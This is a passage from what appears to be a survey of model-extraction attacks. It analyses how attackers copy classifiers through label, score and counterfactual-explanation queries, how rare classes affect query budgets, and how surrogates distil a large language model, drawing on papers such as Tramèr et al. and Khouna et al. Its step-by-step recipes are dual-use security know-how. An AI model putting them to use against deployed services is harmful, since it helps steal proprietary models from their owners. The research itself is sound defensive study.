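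The best CIFAR-10 results show that the attacks found every class. A surrogate that never predicts one of ten equally common classes can't score above 90%, and to reach 89.3% it would need 99% accuracy on the other nine. The CIFAR-100 results are weaker evidence. CaBaGE reached 64.5% with 10 million labels, while the target model scored 77.5%. If the surrogate matched the target model's average accuracy on the classes it had learned, it could reach 64.5% after learning only 84 of the 100 classes.

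An attacker who doesn't know the number of classes wouldn't notice the gap. The attacker also couldn't rely on the 3/q rule, because the generator keeps changing during the attack.

For a class as rare as "flag" in the four-field transaction model, the generator's main difficulty is finding the first example. Suppose the attacker knows that the class exists and includes it in the entropy term. The generator then produces inputs to which the surrogate assigns a higher probability of "flag". But the surrogate has not been trained on any flagged inputs, so these inputs are no more likely than others to be flagged. When the target model returns "allow", the surrogate's estimate for that region falls and the generator produces inputs elsewhere. With label-only access and a class placed at random, the qp bound applies to this search as to any other. With score access, the scores may help guide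 the generator if the score for "flag" rises near the class.

A large enough query budget can still make up for the lack of guidance. Eight million uniformly random queries would find a class with a hit rate of one in a million about eight times on average, but the same number of generated queries might never find it if the generator concentrates on boundaries between common classes. An attacker could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for random inputs.

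After a first hit, these methods might do much better. CaBaGE would fill half of every training batch with copies of the one flagged input from its memory, and the generators would be rewarded for producing inputs that the surrogates also flag. This would in effect be a search around a known example, which could map the rest of the class, but the surrogates could instead memorise that one input. Rosenthal and colleagues say it is still unknown how well current data-free methods work on imbalanced classes and on data other than images. Researchers could test the effect of imbalance by giving a target model one class with a known, very low hit rate and reporting how many queries each attack needs to find that class.

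## Experiments in which the attacker knows something about the data

An attacker who holds even a few real inputs can skip most of the blind search, because submitting them changes the query distribution and therefore the hit rate. Suppose a share w of the queries comes from the natural distribution, where the minority class has prevalence π. Whatever the other queries look like, a single query is both natural and in the class with probability wπ, so

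p ≥ wπ.

With w = 0.1 and π = 0.01, the hit rate is at least 0.001, so the first hit takes at most 1,000 queries on average. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it holds even if the class fills only 10⁻⁴⁶ of a 1,000-dimensional cube, as long as 1% of real inputs belong to it.

An attacker who knows which inputs are real should submit those first. If 1% of real payments are flagged, the attacker would then expect to find a flagged one after 100 queries. The factor w matters when the attacker can't tell which inputs are real, as with a scraped collection in which perhaps one record in ten resembles a real payment. A small file can also run out before the attacker finds a flagged payment, since a file of 100 real payments contains none 37% of the time.

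The bound is of little use for a class that is also rare in real data. At π = 10⁻⁶, an attacker who submits only natural inputs needs a million queries on average to find the class. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in real data has π = 0, so natural inputs will never reveal it.

### What each kind of knowledge can miss

Real samples are the most direct kind of knowledge about the data, but the way they were collected can exclude the rare class. For example, a rival company's file of completed payments leaves out payments that its own fraud filter stopped. If that filter is similar to the target model, the file may contain hardly any payments that the target would flag, however many records it has.

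Related public data can help the attacker find the rare class if it covers the right region. Suppose the public source makes every set of inputs at least 1/c times as likely as the natural distribution does. The hit rate is then at least π/c. With c = 5 and π = 0.01, the attacker needs at most 500 queries on average to find the rare class. If the source never produces anything like the rare class, no finite c satisfies the condition and there is no such bound.

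An attacker who knows only the separate distribution of each feature can need more queries than one who samples uniformly. In the four-field transaction model, a uniform query meets all four conditions with probability 0.0001, so the average wait is 10,000 queries. If each condition holds in 3% of real payments, an attacker who draws each field independently from its real distribution has a hit rate of 0.03⁴, or 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, and an average wait of 1.2 million queries. The values in each field are more realistic, but drawing them independently loses the correlation that makes 1% of real payments meet all four conditions. An attacker who also knew the correlation would have a hit rate of 1%.

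A pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, changes the hit rate only if the attacker uses it to choose or generate queries. Starting the surrogate from a pretrained model reduces the number of examples it needs to learn a class, but the attacker still has to obtain those examples. With a seed example, the attacker doesn't have to search for a first hit in the region the example comes from, but still has to search for one in any other region.

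Knowing the name of a class can be as useful to an attacker as having data. Photographs of one rare bird may be a tiny share of all photographs, but anyone can find some by typing the bird's name into an image search. No equivalent search exists for card payments that a particular company would flag.

### Half the training data, or none of it

Shafran and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from real data by giving them between 0 and 50% of the target model's training set. One target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.54% accuracy. The other was a language model trained on MNLI, with 83.64% accuracy. The MNLI task is to determine whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the main experiments, attackers had score access to both targets.

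Attackers who submitted only their real inputs did well with surprisingly few.

| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 surrogate | MNLI surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Other attackers added filler to their real inputs until the total equalled the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10, the filler was random images, house numbers from SVHN or photographs from CIFAR-100. For MNLI, it was random strings of letters, random strings of real words or real sentences from Wikipedia. Another CIFAR-10 attacker could add 20 million images from Truong and colleagues' generator.

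Filler helped most when the attacker had little of the training data. It improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by no more than 1.4% for one with half of it. An attacker with 10% of the data gained about 3 percentage points by filling the other 90% of the budget with random images. Adding more filler brought diminishing returns.

The type of filler mattered most for the attackers with the least real data. With 1% of the training data and label-only access, attackers reached an accuracy of 26.43% using images of random noise and 68.14% using photographs of house numbers. Like pictures of ships and cats, photographs of house numbers have edges, shading and objects against a background, all of which noise lacks.

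Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to natural data matters more than the method of choosing queries. Their results support this for balanced classes. Their attacker with the least real data had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 500 images, or about 50 from each class. If a class made up only 0.1% of the natural data, a random sample of 500 images would contain no examples of it 61% of the time. The experiments therefore show how quickly a surrogate learns from real examples, but they don't test the search for a rare class.

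The difficulty of the task also affects how much data an attacker needs. On SVHN and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative, 5% of the training data was enough to copy the model successfully. The size of the target network made almost no difference.

### A target model that misleads strangers

Filler can help only if the target's answers to unrelated inputs reveal something about its answers to real ones. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a boundary in two dimensions. If the boundary is one straight line through the origin, an attacker can find its slope from two points anywhere. If the line bends at the edges of the region that real inputs occupy, an attacker who doesn't know where those edges are must fit five numbers from at least six points. In a version with more bends, the attacker must fit nine numbers from at least ten points, even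 though the boundary inside that region is the same.

They then built this effect into real target models. If the original model's confidence in its answer is above a threshold, the modified model returns that answer. If it is below the threshold, the modified model finds the stored reference point most similar to the input, picks a class other than that point's, and returns plausible scores for the class it picked. Similar inputs usually get the same false class, so the false answers have their own boundaries for the surrogate to learn.

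Accuracy then fell to about the level an attacker reached without filler, and sometimes below it. The drop was smaller for MNLI when the filler consisted of real words or sentences, because these share much of their vocabulary with the real data and the original model classified them with high confidence.

This modification also gives honest users some false answers. With a 90% threshold on the stricter of two confidence scales, 15.9% of genuine CIFAR-10 test images received false answers, and the target's accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 84.1%. On MNLI, accuracy dropped from 83.6% to 72.8%. Shafran and colleagues present the modification as a way to measure what attacks depend on, not as a finished defence.

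With only two classes, switching away from "allow" leaves only "flag", so the same trick would make a transaction model flag unfamiliar inputs that most resemble allowed payments. A blind attacker might then see the rare label within a few queries. But those hits would come from the falsely labelled region, and bisecting between one of them and an allowed payment would trace the boundary of that region. A high hit rate is useful only if the hits resemble the inputs the attacker cares about.

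### What a label is worth

An attacker could also pay people to label the data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. Compared with Amazon's price, an attack with 20 million generated queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while an attack with 3,000 real images, 5% of the collection, is cheaper if each query costs less than $0.80.

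The 80-cent figure overstates the attack's advantage because it compares the cost of a copy trained on 3,000 images with the cost of labelling all 60,000. Labelling the same 3,000 images by hand would cost $120 at Amazon's rate of 4 cents each, so querying the target model is cheaper only below 4 cents per query. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per prediction, hand labelling would have cost 400 times as much as querying.

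Surrogates trained on the target's answers were about as accurate as surrogates trained on the true labels. Shafran and colleagues infer that an attacker with enough real data uses the target only as a labelling service, and not always the cheapest one. That is a fair conclusion about theft, but an attacker who wants fidelity still needs the target's answers, because human labellers can judge whether a payment looks fraudulent but not whether this particular model would stop it.

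The comparison also assumes that collecting CIFAR-10 images takes almost no effort, because anyone can search the internet by category. An attacker who has to collect payments without knowing which will be flagged needs 100 real payments, on average, for each flagged example, no matter who labels them.

### One random image in ten million

Shafran and colleagues also estimate how often a random query lands among the in-distribution inputs. They put the rate at 0.00001% for CIFAR-10, or one image in ten million, and 0.01% for MNLI. These figures don't measure how often blind queries find a given class, so they aren't evidence that such queries almost never do.

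The estimate counts a random input as in-distribution if the target model gives its preferred class a probability of at least 90%. The softmax function turns a classifier's raw number z for each class into a probability,

probability of class k = e^(zₖ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Ordinary models use T = 1. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which class comes first. The estimates of 0.00001% and 0.01% use T = 2. At T = 1, the shares are 59% and 45%.

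Doubling the temperature makes the 90% threshold much stricter. If there are ten classes and the nine losing classes have equal raw numbers, a probability of 90% at T = 2 corresponds to 99.86% at T = 1. Most random images evidently pass the 90% threshold at T = 1, but almost none pass it at T = 2.

The higher temperature separates noise from genuine images better. At T = 1, 95.3% of genuine test images pass the threshold, along with 59% of the noise. At T = 2, almost no noise passes, but only 84.1% of the genuine images do. For MNLI, the test at T = 2 rejects about a third of genuine inputs.

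None of the four percentages measures how often random queries reach a minority class, which depends on how often the target model ranks that class first. The model could be confident about half of all random images and label every one of those a frog, or it could spread low-confidence answers over all ten classes. Low-confidence answers can also be useful, since the most informative queries often lie near a decision boundary, where confidence is low.

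### Learning a class from images that leave it out

In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) tested whether an attacker can learn a class without querying any examples of it. Their target model classified images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes, and returned a probability for each class. The attacker had the training images except those of certain withheld classes.

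In a stricter version, Zhang and colleagues removed every image that the target gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a withheld class. This also removed lookalikes from other classes. If ankle boots were withheld, for example, any sneaker with a probability above 10% of being an ankle boot was removed too.

The table gives recall and precision on the withheld classes. Recall is measured here against the true labels. Precision is the share of the surrogate's predictions of those classes that were right.

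| Classes withheld | Recall | Precision | Recall, lookalikes removed | Precision, lookalikes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 97.8% | 86.0% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 98.9% | 79.6% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 93.2% | 75.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 84.4% | 16.9% | 64.6% |

The surrogate reached 86% recall on ankle boots, even though the target never gave that class as its top prediction. This was possible because the target returned probabilities. Each picture of a sneaker or sandal received a small probability for "ankle boot", and the surrogate learned how that probability varied between pictures.

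In the stricter version, an attacker with label-only access would have had no images labelled as the withheld class, and ordinary training would not have taught the surrogate to predict it. The highest of ten probabilities is always at least 10%, so an image that scores no more than 10% for a class practically never receives its label.

Even when the model returns probabilities, the remaining images must be varied enough. When only shirts and bags remained, recall on the other eight classes fell to 16.9%. A card-payment model has only two classes, so an attacker without flagged payments has examples of only one, although allowed payments may well be more varied than bags.

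Zhang and colleagues also queried the clothing model with handwritten digits from MNIST, and the surrogate reached 66.7% accuracy on clothing. With white noise as queries, the surrogate reached 62.6% when both it and the target were LeNet, a small network, but between 11.5% and 40.9% for the eight other combinations of networks. These noise results are the best test accuracies observed, and an attacker would need test images to select them. They still show that the target's answers to unnatural inputs can carry a good deal of information about natural ones, as the generator experiments did with much larger query budgets.

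### Choosing queries from public collections

Attacks that use public data can also work when the target returns only labels. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) starts with random queries from a public collection and trains a first surrogate on the answers. In each later round, it selects the inputs about which the surrogate is most uncertain and narrows these to a varied subset. From that subset, it submits the inputs closest to earlier queries that the surrogate still gets wrong.

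| Target model | Public queries | Number of queries | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.82% | 73.98% |
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 90.82% | 81.06% |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 94.83% | 86.83% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 91.82% | 56.11% |
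| BERT, BBC news topics | AG News articles | 1,070 | 98.65% | 87.01% |

The paper reports two of these results inconsistently. The running text gives 86.83% for the digit model queried with photographs, which is also the result for the small image network and was probably copied by mistake. For BBC News, the text reports 85.45% after 474 queries.

Photographs of aeroplanes and cats produced a better copy of the digit classifier than handwritten letters did, with about half as many queries. The classifier is a logistic regression, which applies the same linear rule to every input, so queries don't have to resemble digits to reveal its weights. The ResNet is not linear, and its surrogate reached only 56%, even though the ImageNet photographs used as queries resemble CIFAR-10 images far more than cats resemble digits. Unrelated data therefore works much better when the target applies the same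 rule to every input.

Karmakar and Basu's selection method outperformed the best competing method by 3 to 21 percentage points in every row. But it starts with random draws from the public collection and, like the generator methods, has no information to guide its choices until a second label appears.

Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, sent random sentences from Wikipedia to an online hate-speech detector and found that one class outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1. At that ratio, about 3% of queries fall in the smaller class.

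They then attacked their own hate-speech models with label-only access. With 191 random Wikipedia sentences as queries, the surrogate's fidelity averaged 45.2% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0. Ten independently trained surrogates would be unlikely to agree with the target on the same share of test sentences unless they all gave every sentence the same label. If so, the target gave the other label to 54.8% of the test sentences, but that label was so rare among the queries that the surrogates never predicted it.

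The collapse probably happened because the queries contained too few examples of the smaller class, rather than none. At a ratio of 30 to 1, 191 queries contain about six such examples on average, and the chance of none is about 0.2%. Six examples among 191 may be too few for a large language model to learn from without correction for the imbalance. With 574 random sentences, fidelity was still only 47.7%.

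Dai and colleagues' remedy uses the name of the class. The attack pairs each Wikipedia sentence with the statement "This is a hate speech" and runs the pair through a public language model trained to predict whether one sentence implies another. It keeps a sentence if the model gives at least a 95% probability that the statement follows from it. This filtering uses no queries to the target. The attack then sorts the sentences it kept into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget and submits the most central sentence of each cluster.

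| Method | 191 queries | 382 queries | 574 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 45.2% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Sentences the surrogate is least certain about | 53.2% | 67.1% | 78.7% |
| Filtered and clustered sentences | 75.8% | 79.1% | 81.0% |

The filter helps most at the smallest budget. By 574 queries, choosing sentences by uncertainty worked almost as well, presumably because the surrogate had by then been trained on enough examples of both classes to give a useful estimate of the boundary between them. The filter is also fairly crude, and one sentence it selected describes the antisemitism of the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele but is not hate speech. Sentences like this may still be worth querying, since they are likely to lie close to the boundary.

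In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues changed only the source of the queries. The target classified film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. With 120 random queries, fidelity was 53.4% using Wikipedia, 70.8% using sentences from other film reviews and 75.5% using the target's own training reviews. With 800 queries, the figures were 66.8%, 77.4% and 85.6%, so 800 queries from Wikipedia gave lower fidelity than 120 from either set of reviews.

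The better a rare class's name describes it, the more useful the filter is to an attacker looking for that class. "Hate speech" describes its class fairly well, but "payments that this company's model flags" gives a language model very little information about which payments those are.

### Starting from a pretrained surrogate

An attacker can also put prior knowledge into the surrogate instead of the queries. Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, gave every attacker 5,000 label-only queries, chosen at random from ImageNet. Their main surrogate was ViT-L/16, a network of about 300 million parameters pretrained on 14 million images. The attacker trained only the network's last layer.

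| Data the target classifies | Fidelity to a ViT-L/16 target | Fidelity to a ResNet-18 target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.28% | 73.20% |
| Indoor-67 (67 classes) | 60.52% | 40.22% |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | 62.94% | 46.23% |

The 94.28% is far above what the other small-budget attacks achieved, but it also reflects an unusually favourable match. The target and surrogate used the same pretrained network, so before the first query they already differed only in the last layer.

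The surrogate copied from the ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10 was more accurate than the target (82.97% versus 80.74%), but it was not a very faithful copy, since the two agreed on only 73.20% of images.

ResNet-18 was hard to copy partly because its owner had also trained only the last layer. When Raj and Varma trained all of its layers, the target's accuracy rose to 96.54% and the copy's fidelity to about 90%. They still found the pretrained transformers easier to copy, but by much less than the 21 points in the table.

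Without pretraining, the same kind of attack can fail even with ideal queries, so the surrogate's starting weights can matter as much as the relevance of the queries. When Zhang and colleagues copied a Caltech-256 model using 10,000 queries from the target's own dataset, a pretrained surrogate reached 78.1% accuracy and a randomly initialized one reached 20.1%. Shafran's CIFAR-10 attackers, who needed 5,000 real training images to reach 79% accuracy, also used a randomly initialized surrogate, following the set-up of Truong and colleagues.

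Pretraining lets an attacker learn a class from fewer examples, but the attacker still has to find the first one. After that, a handful of examples might be enough to recognise the rest of the class, because a pretrained network may already place similar inputs close together. The experiments above don't test this for a class that appears only once or twice.

### More queries for a language model

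An attacker copying a language model starts with even more prior knowledge, since the surrogate can usually answer questions before the attack begins. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for four attacks that use only the text the target outputs. The target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the surrogate started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

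The attacks took most of their queries from a pool made up of 80% prompts that people had written to chatbots and 20% questions from eleven collections on mathematics, science and general knowledge. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the target's answers. SODA adds training that favours the target's answers over the surrogate's own. Model Leeching wraps the pool's questions in templates and keeps only the extracted answer, while QEDKS writes its own follow-up questions.

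Accuracy in the table is an average over six tests. Similarity measures how closely the surrogate's answers match the target's in wording and meaning. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near zero is about what unrelated text would get.

| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
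| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries did not clearly improve the surrogate's accuracy and often made its answers less like the target's. Most of the surrogate's 60% accuracy probably came from its earlier training, so accuracy on general tests is a poor measure of what it learned from the target. These results therefore don't show that 100 queries capture everything worth copying.

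The training procedure may also have hurt the results at the largest budget. There, 46% of the four-word sequences in SeqKD's answers repeated an earlier one, compared with 12% after 100 queries. Liu and colleagues didn't adjust each attack's training configuration to the budget, so more careful training might well have made better use of the 10,000 answers.

A language model has no minority class in the strict sense, but it can receive rare kinds of request, and the wπ calculation applies to them too. School science questions from ARC-Challenge make up 0.75% of the pool. A random set of 100 queries has a 47% chance of including none of them, while a set of 1,000 includes 7.5 on average. If the target behaved unusually on a kind of request that appeared once in 100,000 prompts, even the largest budget would miss it about 90% of the time, and a test average over ordinary questions would hardly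 change.

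## Experiments in which the answers carry more than a label

The qp bound depends on a label-only attacker getting the same answer to every query before the first hit. If the target model also returns a score, two allowed payments can get different answers, and the attacker can use the difference to choose the next query. Scores also loosen the counting limit, because a score with 16 significant digits can carry about 53 bits instead of one.

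Answers that carry more than a label help with extraction only if they vary among inputs that have the same label. The raw output of the fifteen-unit network did not vary in this way, but the outputs of many ordinary models reveal far more.

### Three "allow" answers that locate the flagged region

Logistic regression gives an input x the score

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. The model flags the input if s is above 1/2, which happens when w·x + b is positive. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker can invert this formula:

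ln(s/(1 − s)) = w·x + b.

The attacker knows x and s, so each answer gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers. The attacker can solve for all of them with d + 1 inputs, none of which has to be flagged, as long as no equation follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet this condition.

Suppose a model has two features, each between 0 and 1, and the attacker submits three inputs.

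| Input | Score for "flag" | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0000502 | −9.9 | b = −9.9 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0198 | −3.9 | w₁ + b = −3.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00273 | −5.9 | w₂ + b = −5.9 |

The solution is w₁ = 6, w₂ = 4 and b = −9.9, so the model flags an input when 6x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 9.9. This region is a small triangle in the corner where both features are close to 1, and the attacker has located it exactly from three answers, all labelled "allow". The triangle covers 1/4,800 of the square, so uniform random queries would take 4,800 attempts on average to hit it.

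Querying the four corners would also have found the triangle. With 100 features there are far too many corners to try, but solving the equations takes only 101 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on several datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every real and uniformly random input tested. An effective label-only attack on the same models took about 2,050 queries on average. The gap should be wider for a rare class, because a label-only attacker must find a flagged input before searching for the boundary. Solving the equations takes d + 1 queries whatever the hit rate.

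For a neural network the equations aren't linear, so the attacker fits the surrogate to the scores by gradient descent. One network had 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. With 11,125 queries, the surrogate agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.99% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. With 1,112 queries, it agreed on 98.17% and 94.32%, respectively.

### How rounding brings the search back

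If the service in the two-feature example rounds its scores to four decimal places, the attacker sees 0.0001, 0.0198 and 0.0027. The first is about twice the true score. Solving the equations now gives weights of about 5.3 and 3.3 and a constant of −9.2. Even at (1, 1), the total is −0.6, so the result is a constant surrogate that never flags anything.

Rounding distorts small scores most, so the attacker can reduce the error by querying inputs with larger scores. The first three answers show that raising either feature raises the score. Two more queries, at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), return 0.1301 and 0.0522. Together with the score at (1, 0), they give weights of 6.00 and 4.00 and a constant of −9.90, which is enough to recover the flagged corner.

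Rounding hinders the attacker more when the scores saturate, meaning they round to 0 or 1 at the precision the service reports. Multiplying both weights and the constant by ten leaves the boundary where it was but changes the totals for the three original inputs to −99, −39 and −59. BigML, a prediction service, reported scores to five decimal places, so any total below about −12.2 would give 0.00000. All three inputs would therefore get the same score, and the attacker couldn't write down a single equation.

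The qp bound still applies until the attacker finds a non-zero score, but p is now the probability that a query returns one. In this example, 3.6% of the square has a non-zero score, so a random search takes about 28 queries instead of 4,800. Because the scores rise gradually towards the boundary, the region with non-zero scores is larger than the flagged class. With many features, though, even this larger region may be too small to find.

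The number format also matters. Amazon's service returned 16 significant digits, enough to report a "flag" score of 10⁻⁴³ accurately. If a service with the same precision returns only the score of the predicted class, the attacker sees exactly 1, because 1 − 10⁻⁴³ rounds to 1.

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on linear models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. They measured the average error on ordinary test inputs, which can stay low even if the surrogate misses a rare class, as happened in the example with four decimal places.

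### Telling one "allow" from another in a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time. Each series of tests ends at a leaf, which corresponds to a box in the input space where every input gets the same label and score. The score doesn't change gradually, so there are no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead use the score to identify the leaf. If two leaves have different scores, the attacker can tell them apart even when both are labelled "allow".

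The attack starts from any input and varies one feature at a time across its range. Each leaf is a box in the input space, so if both ends of the range fall in the same leaf, everything between them does too. If the ends fall in different leaves, bisection finds the thresholds that separate them. The attack then repeats the process from each new leaf.

Suppose the four-field transaction model is a tree that checks its four conditions in turn, and each condition covers the top tenth of a field. The tree has four "allow" leaves and one "flag" leaf. Raising the amount moves a typical input into a second "allow" leaf with a different score. Then changing the hour moves it into a third, and so on, so the attacker finds the conditions one at a time. Locating all four thresholds, each to within a thousandth of its range, takes about 200 queries in total. A blind attacker would need 10,000 on average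 just to find the first flagged input.

The method fails if many leaves share the same score. Tramèr and colleagues perfectly extracted a tree with 318 leaves, all distinguishable, using 101,057 queries. A smaller tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers, and the copy agreed with it on only 86.4% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. The service also allowed queries with some features left blank. Evaluation then stops at the first node that tests a blank feature, so the attacker can work down from the top of the tree. With such queries, the attack copied the steak tree perfectly using 4,013 queries and needed only 29,609 for the larger tree.

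### Explanations that contain a seed example

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual explanation, an input close to the user's own that would have received a different answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the same application with a higher income. If a transaction service explained every answer this way, an attacker who submitted an allowed payment would get back a similar payment that the model flags. The attacker would then have a seed example after one query, however rare the class.

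Angluin's learner lacked this kind of reply. But the attacker gets one only if the service explains the majority answer. A bank has good reason to tell rejected applicants how to get approved, but a payment company has little reason to tell customers how an allowed payment could get flagged.

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes attacks on small neural networks trained on three datasets. The networks predicted whether a person in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year (Adult Income), whether an offender in Florida would reoffend (COMPAS), and whether a Taiwanese credit-card customer would default (Default Credit). The attacker requested a label and one counterfactual for each input and trained a surrogate on both.

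The table shows fidelity on real test records, averaged over ten attacks. The attacker didn't know the network's design, and the explanation method didn't use the training data.

| Dataset | Inputs the attacker submits | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Real records | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| COMPAS | Real records | 89.1% | 90.1% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
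| Default Credit | Real records | 96.9% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Adult Income | Each attribute drawn from its real distribution | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Adult Income | Uniformly random | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Aïvodji and colleagues compare these results with an ordinary label-only attack, whose fidelity on Adult Income was only 81.3% after 8,059 queries. But that attack seems to have failed for a reason unrelated to counterfactuals. Its surrogate was 76.06% accurate, whether or not the attacker knew the network's design. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so the surrogate almost certainly predicted that everyone did. The same probably happened on Default Credit, where the surrogate was 77.86% accurate and about 78% of customers didn't default.

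If so, the target assigned about 19% of the Adult Income test records to the smaller class, and the 8,059 labels should have included roughly 1,500 examples of it. Better training would probably have produced a much better surrogate from those labels, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of counterfactuals.

The 81.3% is still useful as an estimate of the constant surrogate's fidelity. The attacker improved on it by 13.6 percentage points with 1,000 real records and their counterfactuals, but by only 3.3 points with 1,000 uniformly random inputs, even though the attacker had just as many examples of each class. Seed examples therefore don't remove the need to know where real inputs lie.

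Aïvodji and colleagues note that their training set has balanced classes by construction. With two classes, each input and its counterfactual have opposite labels, so exactly half the examples belong to the minority class, however rarely the queries themselves land in it. But none of their classes was very rare, and the balance doesn't guarantee that the examples cover the whole class. If the service returns the nearest counterfactual, the attacker finds a flagged region only when it is the nearest one to some query. A tiny, isolated region may be the nearest to half of all inputs and turn up within a few queries, while a region behind a larger one may be the nearest to almost none.

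### Cutting the input space into boxes

An attacker can find every region if the service lets them choose where to look for a counterfactual. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume the attacker can submit an input with a box around it. The service returns the nearest input inside the box that gets a different answer, or reports that there is none.

The attack starts with a box containing the whole input space and repeats the same steps for each box:

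1. Query the centre of the box for its label.
2. Request the nearest counterfactual inside the box.
3. If there is one, cut the box at the value of each feature that differs between the centre and the counterfactual, and add the pieces to the list of boxes to examine.
4. If there is none, give the whole box the centre's label.

The cuts fall in the right places because every boundary of a tree is a threshold on one feature. The nearest counterfactual lies just across a boundary, so each feature that had to change has moved only as far as a threshold.

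In the tree version of the four-field model, the centre has every field at 0.5, and the nearest flagged input has all four just above 0.9. The first counterfactual therefore reveals all four thresholds. These divide the input space into at most 16 boxes, and one request per box confirms that it contains no further boundary, so extraction takes at most 17 counterfactual requests.

Khouna and colleagues prove that the finished surrogate agrees with the target on every possible input. The attack finishes a box only after the service has confirmed that no input in it gets a different answer. Even a flagged leaf that fills a trillionth of a box prevents this confirmation, although a billion random test inputs would probably all miss it.

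The number of requests depends on how many thresholds the tree has and how they combine. If the thresholds divide the space like a chessboard, with the answer changing from square to square, the attack has to examine every square. With 20 features and three thresholds on each, the attack by Khouna and colleagues needs about 2.2 trillion requests in the worst case, while an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to prove that it is correct may need only 121. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that divides the space in this way can do better in the worst case.

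Real models were much easier to copy. The next table shows the average number of queries needed to copy random forests trained on COMPAS. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Requests for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The attack needed so few queries for forests with thousands of nodes partly because these models take only five features, three of which have just two values. Many nodes are therefore redundant. For single trees, the attack usually took far fewer queries than the one by Tramèr and colleagues, but the advantage was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

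Surrogates trained on 3,000 ordinary counterfactual queries also reached between 98% and 100% fidelity on COMPAS. Khouna and colleagues measured fidelity partly on 3,000 uniform inputs. By the 3/q rule, a surrogate that agreed with the model on all of those inputs could still disagree with it on 0.1% of the input space, which is ten times the share of the flagged class in the four-field model. The box method doesn't depend on such a test.

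Its guarantee depends on an unusually helpful service. In the experiments, an exact optimisation program searched the forest for counterfactuals. A service that uses a quicker approximate search might miss a small leaf and wrongly confirm that a box is uniform. Magara and colleagues add that real services rarely let users restrict the search to a chosen box.

### Feature rankings and borrowed thresholds

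Other explanations show which features mattered most for a decision. SHAP gives each feature a number for its contribution to the decision. LIME makes many small changes to the input, collects the target's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. For tabular data, LIME also reports an interval for each important feature, such as "rainfall between 60 and 90".

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses these explanations to choose queries. The attacker starts with a few inputs from each class, changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, submits the modified inputs and repeats. With LIME, the attacker sets each changed feature to a value just outside the reported interval. The attacker then trains the surrogate on all the answers.

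In this method, the attacker starts with a seed example of every class. Oksuz and colleagues say that the attack can also start from a default input, but that it then explores less and needs a larger query budget.

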